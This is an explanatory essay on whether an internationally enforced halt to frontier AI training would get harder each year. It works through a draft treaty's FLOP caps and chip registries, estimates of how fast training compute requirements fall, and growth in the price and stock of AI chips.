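# Why an enforceable halt to AI development may get harder each year

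## What an enforceable halt would have to control

A halt to AI development would stop the training of more capable general AI, meaning systems that handle a broad range of tasks, as chatbots and coding assistants do. Most supporters fear that developers will lose control of systems more capable than people, or that someone will use them to build weapons. A halt is enforceable if states can verify that it is being followed and impose it on those who would not comply. People who disagree about whether a halt would be wise can still agree on whether states could enforce one.

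Enforcement matters because a voluntary stop would not last long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

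The question became one of practical policy in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI down, though not to slow it down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Sanders and Casar, two progressive members of the US Congress, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in every area) and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place.

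### Chips, training and weights

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A big language model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training sets the weights. The network is given a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, then the computer calculates how to shift every weight slightly to make that prediction better. This repeats over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers then usually do further training, called post-training, to teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs, which doesn't change the weights.

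AI development depends on simple arithmetic on an enormous scale. Each step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. "Compute" means both this computation and the chips that supply it. Developers use specialized AI chips that carry out many operations at once. Analysts usually compare these chips with Nvidia's H100, which performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and convert other chips into H100-equivalents.

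Training needs far more hardware than inference, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 100 billion weights needs about two operations per weight to process one token, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Training takes about three times as much per token, because the computer must also work backward through the network to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would keep a single H100 running at full speed for about 70,000 days. Finishing in ten weeks would take a thousand H100s working together, and more in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed. Generating a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which is a fraction of a second's work for one chip. Memory is the tighter limit for inference. At one byte each, this model's weights fill 100 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s.

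As of 2025, training one of the most powerful models took more than 100,000 chips running for months, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a halt. A company with millions of customers also needs large data centers to run many copies of the model at once. But one copy needs few chips, and anyone who obtains the weights can run one. A halt that acts only after training has finished would therefore have to police a far greater number of much smaller machines.

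### Why regulators reach for compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, as are the weights of a finished model, so they can be copied without taking them from anyone and sent across a border in seconds. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count and owners can keep other people from using. Thousands of chips in one place also draw a conspicuous amount of electricity.

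Very few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips that go into them, mostly using a process that probably only two or three of its plants support. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Each machine is about the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips use. If Anyone Builds It estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to rebuild this supply chain. However, Scher and colleagues note that China already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips.

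Large data centers are also hard to hide. They give off heat that satellites can see, and they need transmission lines. A government could put one inside a mountain and run it on diesel generators, but *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that 10,000 advanced chips would need roughly one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips roughly twenty.

All of this depends on scale, because ten thousand chips need a visible power supply, unlike ten. Sastry and colleagues write that better algorithms, better hardware, deliberate evasion and dangerous narrow models that need little compute could all weaken control of compute. They also recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls, mainly to protect privacy. Whoever enforced a halt would come under pressure to ignore that advice if dangerous training ever became possible on small machines.

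### One halt in detail

The most complete public plan for a halt is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, and describe their numbers as best guesses. In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that other states join. Both sit on an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and a technical body under it runs inspections and updates the treaty's definitions.

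The core of the draft is a training cap, which legally bars anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must declare the run in advance and give inspectors the code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. One American and one Chinese inspector, both physically present, must approve the run in writing. It may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. The draft counts operations in the developer's number format or converts them to 16-bit operations, whichever gives the higher total, so developers can't reduce the official count by switching to lower precision.

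Existing models would stay in use under a halt. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of those were open-weight models, which anyone may download. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could recall these, and aim to stop people from substantially improving them. Their proposed treaty would therefore ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP and count any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training.

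To enforce the cap, states must know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and either move it to a declared facility or declare the facility it is already in. Chips in separate buildings would count as one cluster if fast links join them or if they work on the same job. Each state would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers within the same period, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

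The 16-chip threshold follows from the FLOP limits. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, but Scher and colleagues assume that it achieves half its 8-bit top speed in practice, or about 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 16 of them need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The same calculation works for larger clusters, and the results can be compared with their judgment of how easily states could find clusters of each size.

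| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Finding it, in the judgment of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
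| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A halt would be weakest against clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips. A hidden cluster of 100, worth about $3 million at 2025 prices, would break the 10^24 FLOP cap in four months, and no one can be confident that inspectors would find it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that even the 16-chip rule "probably isn't reliably monitorable." It argues that the damage would be limited because a run slightly over the cap, using 2025 methods, would produce a model no better than many that are already public. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. As training methods improve, however, a run of the same size would produce a more capable model.

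Further articles cover new chips and the use of registered ones. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to installation in a declared facility, and plants they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales to states outside the treaty would be refused by default. In the declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras, power and heat measurements, and repeat runs of declared jobs to confirm that the chips were used as the owner reported. One method is to connect the chips only with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so the facility could run an existing model but not train a new one. Chips whose use inspectors could not verify would have to be switched off.

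The draft puts no cap on inference, a choice that is already out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research substantially, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By June 2026, Nolan reported, Anthropic said that its Claude models were writing most of the code added to its codebase. A halt that began now would need rules for how people may use existing models, and Scher and colleagues expected such use to be much harder to monitor.

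The remaining provisions are meant to prevent evasion of the cap. The treaty would restrict research that improves AI chips, allows training outside monitored facilities, or makes training more efficient, since better methods would let developers train more capable models within a fixed FLOP limit. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could start with sanctions and, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, go as far as targeted cyber or military operations against the facilities. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the other members made sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

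### Why the cap counts FLOP

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. After training, a dangerous model would already exist, and someone could copy it. A developer can, however, calculate in advance how many operations (FLOP) a training run will use, and an inspector who knows which chips are running, and for how long, can check the figure from outside.

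Scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs, predict how well a larger model will guess the next token. MIRI argues that this score has no fixed relation to real-world abilities, and that the formulas assume unchanging algorithms and data. MIRI also acknowledges that FLOP is a flawed measure. Better data or methods can make a smaller run produce the stronger model, and researchers understand the effects of post-training and inference much less well than those of the main training run. There are still disputes about how to count FLOP. MIRI describes its choice of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this much compute, with the methods available when the treaty starts, is not enough for superintelligence. Neither MIRI nor anyone else has evidence that would set the number more precisely.

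The Sanders–Casar bill defines its target by capability. The sponsors' summary describes superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and it gives no FLOP figure. This definition is closer to what people fear than a compute threshold would be, but the new agency would have to judge from a company's plans what a model that does not yet exist will be able to do.

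Laws already in force in the European Union and California use FLOP thresholds to impose duties on developers, but neither law forbids any training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then takes on extra safety duties. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains, relies on disclosure rather than restrictions on capabilities. The draft treaty would ban runs a tenth the size of the European threshold and a hundredth the size of the Californian one.

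The two kinds of threshold also face political pressure in opposite directions. A reporting threshold aimed at the few leading developers has to rise as ordinary models grow, while a training cap has to fall as methods improve, because the same FLOP then produces a more capable model. The European Commission can revise its reporting threshold without a new law, and France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, though Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Governments have some practice raising reporting thresholds but none lowering training caps.

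### Four meanings of "harder"

The claim that a halt gets harder each year can mean that it gets more expensive, more intrusive, harder to verify, or impossible. Evidence for one of these often isn't evidence for the others.

A halt gets more expensive when it takes more money and staff to be equally confident that everyone is complying. Each additional large data center needs inspectors and cameras, and each year of growth leaves more businesses that depend on AI chips and would lose from restrictions. These costs don't let anyone cheat, so if the number of very large data centers doubled, a halt might cost twice as much to police and work just as well.

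Enforcing a halt gets more intrusive when inspectors have to look at things they could once ignore. Scher and colleagues foresee that the 16-chip threshold might have to drop to eight. If training requirements kept falling without limit, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Policing inference would be intrusive in another way, since inspectors would have to learn what people ask their models to do.

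As a halt becomes less verifiable, the same monitoring effort gives governments less confidence that others are complying. The main worry is unmonitored compute, meaning chips that authorities have not located or cannot inspect. Washington might hide nothing and still be unable to prove it to Beijing, and Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips. Governments can often regain confidence by spending more or inspecting more intrusively. For example, the draft does not require states to register every sale of a single AI chip, but its designers considered that rule and could add it.

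A halt becomes impossible when no amount of money or intrusion could enforce it, a moment people call a point of no return. In 2025, If Anyone Builds It put that point in the future: "We're not there, but it gets harder every month." The page attributes the trend mainly to the spread of chips and better algorithms, but it does not measure how fast the difficulty is growing or distinguish the four meanings. Its fallback plans for a world that has waited too long would be harder to carry out, restrict personal freedom more and fail more often.

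### Technical and political obstacles

Technical obstacles to a halt, such as chips that no inspector can find, would remain even if every government wanted one. For now, though, the decisive obstacles are political and would disappear if governments changed their minds. Scher and colleagues judged that their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but that states lacked the will to adopt it. Their confidence that a halt is feasible deserves some caution because they want one, and no one has tested their estimates of which clusters states could find.

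*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation. In the simplest version, it would order them to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The order would cover only a few known companies in one country, so it would avoid most of the verification problem. The obstacle is political. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI as a race that the United States is winning, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

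The technical trends matter even while politics blocks a halt, because political obstacles can disappear faster than technical ones. MIRI points out that policies often lack support right up until they suddenly have it, and a serious accident could change minds in a week. Recovering chips that have scattered across thousands of owners would take longer. The technical trends therefore determine what governments could still do on the day they decided to act. They also affect whether governments would decide to act, since a treaty that inspects a few hundred data centers will have more supporters than one that inspects homes.

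Time could help enforcers as well as evaders. Chips could be built to report or limit their own use, which would let inspectors monitor them remotely without gathering them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms robust enough for a treaty between rivals would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones could be ready in months. More than a year after that estimate appeared, they knew of no significant progress.

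## Falling training requirements and the life of a fixed cap

A fixed cap on training compute prevents fewer capabilities each year, even if everyone obeys it, because better network designs, learning methods and training text reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. How long the draft treaty's cap would prevent dangerous models depends mostly on how fast that requirement falls.

### Effective compute and catch-up progress

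Suppose that a developer finds a method that reaches the same capability with half the FLOP. The method has an efficiency gain of 2. If the developer applies it to a full run of 10^24 FLOP, the resulting model will be as good as one that the old method would have needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP to produce. Researchers call this larger number effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × actual training compute

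Many researchers call efficiency gains in AI "algorithmic progress". In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" because the gains come from better training data as well as better algorithms.

Leading developers have been increasing actual compute and improving software at the same time. The actual compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If software also improved by 3× a year, effective compute would grow 15× a year. A training cap stops the growth in actual compute but not the improvement in software.

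Two kinds of software progress affect a halt. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached. Researchers can measure it by comparing older and newer models of similar ability. Frontier progress is the increase in what the best possible model could do with the same compute. It is harder to measure, because nobody knows what the methods of 2020 would have achieved with the compute of 2026. Catch-up can be faster because a follower already knows that the goal is reachable and can sometimes train on a stronger model's outputs, a technique known as distillation. Ho notes that distillation lowers the cost of reaching an existing level but does not let a developer go beyond it.

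Since the draft treaty would leave existing models in use, it makes sense to define the life of a cap as the time until a developer who obeys it can match the strongest model that existed when the halt began. How long that takes depends on the rate of catch-up progress. After that, further gains would let the developer surpass every model from before the halt. Some dangers would arrive sooner. Ho points out that if frontier models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, catch-up progress could soon let novices afford to train such a model themselves.

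### How long a cap of 10^24 FLOP would last

Let R be the compute that a capability requires today, and let g be the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years the requirement is:

R(t) = R / g^t

The cap stops excluding the capability when R(t) has fallen to the level of the cap, so its life is:

t = log(R / cap) / log(g)

The largest known training run is still that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. If the training requirement falls 3× a year, it will reach the cap after about 5.7 years. The table gives the same calculation for faster rates and for two other cases.

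| Yearly fall in requirement (g) | From 5 × 10^26 to 10^24 | From 10^26 to 10^24 | From 5 × 10^26 to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 4.2 years | 9.8 years |
| 10× | 2.7 years | 2.0 years | 4.7 years |
| 20× | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 2.6 years |

The second case starts from 10^26 FLOP because Grok 4 probably used more compute than its capability required. The AI news site Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. By Ho's account, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. But today's best models may have needed more compute than Grok 4. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and in 2025 Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than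 GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs. If the strongest current model took 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the cap would last about two years longer if training requirements fall 3× a year, and about one year longer if they fall 10× a year.

Even good compute figures are rough. In Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, an estimate marked "confident" has a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction, and one marked "likely" a factor of ten. Because the formula uses logarithms, a threefold error in the starting figure changes the life of the cap by a year if g is 3 and by less than six months if g is 10. Errors in g matter more, because raising it from 3 to 10 cuts the life of the cap by more than half.

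The last column uses the draft treaty's lower limit of 10^22 FLOP. It also shows what would happen if governments lowered the cap to keep excluding the same capability. The cap would have to fall by the factor g every year, going from 10^24 to 10^22 in about four years at 3× a year and in two years at 10×. Sixteen H100s can do 10^22 FLOP in a week, so inspectors would then have to find clusters that Scher and colleagues already considered challenging to find in 2025.

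### Estimates of the yearly fall

The figure of 3× a year that Scher and colleagues used in the draft treaty roughly matches the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). For that paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023, each measuring how well a model predicted the next word in one of two standard collections of text. They then fitted a formula in which a model's score depends on its effective compute, assuming that efficiency grows by a constant factor each year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given score halved every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The 90% interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 64 to 1.5 a year.

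That estimate is out of date. It stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the main stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Most of the recent gains in reasoning came from post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, nevertheless gives a rate of 2× to 6× a year, based on a 2024 study.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers newer models and measures what they can do rather than how well they predict text. Its method puts many benchmarks, or standard tests, on one capability scale and models a score as follows:

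capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by some amount in a year, a developer can cut compute by a factor of exp(rise in b / k) and still get the same score. The central estimates were a rise of 0.297 a year and a k of 0.168, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is k, which the researchers had to estimate from only three groups of models, each sharing a training recipe but differing in size. Because k sits inside an exponential, halving it would turn 6× into 34×. Across the three groups, the estimated yearly fall ranged from none to 50×. Looking only at frontier models gave 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

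In December 2025 Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, published a simpler and higher estimate. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher looked for models released from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the compute requirement fell. The median rate of decline across the scores was 16× a year, according to Ho's review for Epoch AI, and giving more weight to the scores with better data raised it to nearly 60×. Scher's overall expectation was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. This estimate comes closest to measuring the catch-up a halt would face, because it counts every way of reaching a score with less compute, including distillation and some post-training.

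Ho's review compares these and other estimates, which range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho also checked one case by hand. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much pre-training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that compute requirements fall 2× to 5× a year. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though Ho warns that the guess might be different on another day. A 10^24 cap would last nine years at 2× a year and about 19 months at 50×.

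### Why the estimates disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from a shortage of data. Scher's line for one score rested on a handful of models and implied that the requirement fell 30,000× a year. Comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 gives an even more absurd rate, since a fivefold drop in one month would compound to a factor of about 240 million over a year. Grok 4 had probably used far more compute than it needed, so most of the drop came from cutting waste that a better developer could have avoided at the time. At other scores the requirement fell only about 2× a year. The median is less sensitive to outliers than the average, which is a good reason to prefer Scher's 16× to the 60×.

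Critics of Scher's estimate raised two further problems. Newer models have had more chance to train on material resembling the benchmarks, so their scores may overstate their general capability. They also do more reasoning when they run, which moves part of the computation from training to inference, which a training cap does not limit. The fall is still large despite these problems. One critic, who thought the method unreliable, still forecast that training requirements at one capability level would drop about 13× over the following year. Ho thinks benchmark training should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because the newer models transfer some of their skills to other tasks.

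In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill identified a deeper problem with the 3× estimate. Ho and colleagues had assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. But some are well ahead, and the quality of a developer's software may affect how much compute it chooses to use. If the developers with the best methods also run the biggest training runs, gains from methods will be attributed to compute, and the estimate of software progress will be too low. If developers with weak methods make up for them with more compute, as some suspect xAI did with Grok 4, the estimate will be too high. Ho accepts that the objection is serious and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study found. However, a later analysis by Whitfill and two colleagues, listed in Ho's review, again produced an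 estimate of 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

However, no estimate fully captures the gains from post-training, because few developers publish how much compute they use for it. According to Ho's review, the first reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute. Anthropic has put post-training progress at 3× a year, but only as an informal guess.

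### Methods that work better at larger scale

All these estimates are based on the assumption that a software improvement reduces compute by the same factor at every scale, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves the compute needed for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the improvements that mattered most.

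They first removed each of the well-known improvements separately from a small language model and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, but a model with all of the improvements was only 7.9× more efficient than the baseline, because the improvements overlapped. That is far below the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

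The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, was the standard design for language before 2017. The Transformer replaced it, and nearly all of today's language models use it. At about 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same accuracy. At about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 29 times less. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3× and 26×, which other writers still quote.) On the team's fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

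If researchers had invented the Transformer and then nothing else, while developers kept spending more on each run, the gap in training compute between the newest model and an equally good LSTM would still have grown every year. An outsider comparing models over the years would see steady software progress, even though nobody had improved the software. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to the Transformer and from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. With the smaller improvements included, the gain reached 3,360× by 2023, or 2.1× a year.

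This result rests on a long extrapolation. The experiments took three days on eight older chips and stayed below roughly 10^18 FLOP, while the 2023 figure applies to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Varying the difference between the two curves' slopes by up to 25% in either direction gives total gains from 485× to 35,860×. The team couldn't rule out that someone could make large LSTMs work better, since few people have tried. Scale may matter for other methods too. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2× from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies that found gains of 7× and 20×, both rising with compute.

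Gains over the LSTM don't help a developer under a cap, because everyone already uses the Transformer. Only improvements over today's methods at the same compute matter. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against the LSTM, but its efficiency gain stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

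Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, concluded that a fixed cap would last longer than the treaty's designers thought. It used figures from the earlier version of the MIT paper to compare progress from 2017 to 2025 under growing budgets with progress at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The gain was 21,400× under growing budgets, doubling about every seven months, and 155× at constant compute, doubling about every 13 months, or 1.9× a year. At the slower rate, a 10^24 FLOP cap would last almost ten years. Even 1.9× may be too fast, since most of the gain at constant compute came from one step, the switch to the Transformer. Forethought argued that governments would therefore have less need for the draft treaty's restrictions on research, which are among its most controversial provisions.

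However, this argument covers only pre-training. Forethought thinks post-training methods probably depend on scale too, because small models have too few successes to learn from, but it calls the evidence inconclusive. A cap of 10^24 FLOP may still be large enough for scale-dependent methods to work. It is almost 80 times the largest budget in Gundlach and colleagues' 2023 calculation, so a capped developer would keep most of the benefit of the methods already in use.

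### Better data

Ho suggests that better training data may be another reason why requirements have fallen so fast. GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3 use fairly similar algorithms, yet if efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient after nearly six years. Data may account for much of that difference. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter the text heavily, generate some of it with other models and pay experts to write examples. The leading companies spend billions of dollars on this data.

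Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of better data and better recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public text collection. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At that size, six years of better data cut the compute needed by 12×, and six years of better recipes cut it by 3.7×.

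Changing both together saved less than the product of the two figures. The combined gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Patel and Han give several reasons why this is below the 3× of Ho and colleagues: they used small models, they didn't test data written by experts or by other models, and different data might have worked better on other tests.

A similar rate comes from nanochat, a small program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. The original cost OpenAI about $43,000 seven years earlier. A skeptical essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), attributes this 600-fold saving to hardware that is 6× cheaper, learning algorithms that are 5× better, code that runs 2.5× faster on its chips and data that is 8× better. This split is an informed guess by someone who claims no expertise in training models. Cheaper chips and faster code save money without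 reducing the number of operations, so they don't help a developer stay under a FLOP limit. Better algorithms and data do reduce it, by this estimate 40× over seven years, or 1.7× a year. At that rate a 10^24 cap would last almost 12 years, and at Patel and Han's 1.57× it would last nearly 14.

These slow rates describe small models that learned from public text, and a well-funded developer under a cap could do better. If progress comes mainly from data, it won't stop when compute stops growing, because a developer can clean, buy or generate better text for a run of any size. Better data may help a capped developer most. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter more for small models, which have less capacity to spare for poor text, than for large ones. Forethought cites a study that found filtering the data did more harm than good when there was enough compute.

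Gains from better data could run out, however. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web crawl, and selecting from it more carefully can bring only limited gains. Nobody has published a good measurement of how far AI-generated text can replace web text.

### What a capped developer could still gain

Recent models give some evidence about which explanation is closer to the truth. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Ho notes that capabilities rose over about a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. If so, software can improve quickly even when training runs do not grow, and the longer estimates of how long a cap would last are too optimistic.

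A developer under a cap would still be in a different position from OpenAI in 2025. The figure for GPT-5 covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute in total than it had for GPT-4.5, because it ran more experiments. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Developers need such experiments to learn which data and methods work. The draft treaty would put the chips under inspection and restrict the research, which should slow the fall in requirements, though nobody has measured by how much.

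Experiments under a cap would also be less informative. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits appear only in very large runs looks unimpressive in small ones, so researchers who can't run large experiments may never notice its benefits. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow software progress. A halt that began now would slow progress less in this way than one begun in 2020, because developers have already trained models with hundreds of times more compute than the cap allows and know which of today's methods work at that size.

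## More chips, cheaper chips and chips nobody is tracking

Better methods reduce the FLOP that a given capability requires. Whether anyone could perform those FLOP in secret depends on hardware, and discussions of hardware often confuse three quantities. The price of computation, meaning what a buyer pays for a given number of operations, determines how large a cluster a given budget buys. The total stock is every AI chip in the world. Unmonitored compute is the part of that stock that inspectors can't reach. Anyone who wants to break a halt needs unmonitored compute, so price and total stock matter mainly through their effect on it.

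### The price of computation

Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022. Yet the 2022 chip, the H100, provided 17 times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), which is a doubling about every year and a half. Over the longer period since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years, or grown 1.3× a year. Part of the past gain came from shrinking the usual number format from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink it further, so the slower rate is the safer guide to the next few years.

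The rate appears to be nearly the same for the largest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI clusters grew 2.5× a year while their hardware cost doubled annually, so performance per dollar rose about 1.25× a year.

If each FLOP gets 1.3× cheaper a year, the $3 million that paid for 100 H100s in 2025 would buy the equivalent of 200 by late 2027 and 400 by 2030. A cluster of 400 could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in one month, compared with four months for a cluster of 100. Better methods lower the cost of a capability more than cheaper chips do. If better methods cut the FLOP needed for a capability 3× a year while each FLOP gets 1.3× cheaper, the cost of the capability falls about 4× a year, and better methods account for four-fifths of that fall on a logarithmic scale. They account for nine-tenths if the FLOP needed fall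 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess.

For now, a chip shortage makes secret clusters harder to build, because anyone assembling one in 2026 has to compete with the richest companies in the world for the same chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production had become the limit on how fast companies can add computing power, and that rising costs could price out researchers. Secret clusters would become easier to build if supply caught up with demand, or if a halt itself caused demand to collapse and left owners trying to sell their chips.

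### The total stock

Epoch AI estimates the stock of AI chips by adding up the chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and converting them to H100-equivalents. The total was just over 15 million when Epoch AI launched its public database (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*) and about 20 million by early 2026. The estimates draw on financial filings, analysts and news reports, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its figures a 90% range of about 1.5× in either direction.

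The stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025. Growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. The computing power added each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the latest yearly growth in capacity at 2.6×. If that rate holds to the end of the year, the stock will be about 50 million H100-equivalents.

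This growth comes about equally from more chips and faster ones. In the leading clusters, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year. As chips get faster, a limit written in H100-equivalents becomes more intrusive, because fewer chips are needed to reach it. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Seven of these chips would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. If chips keep improving at 1.6× a year, a single chip will exceed the limit by about 2031.

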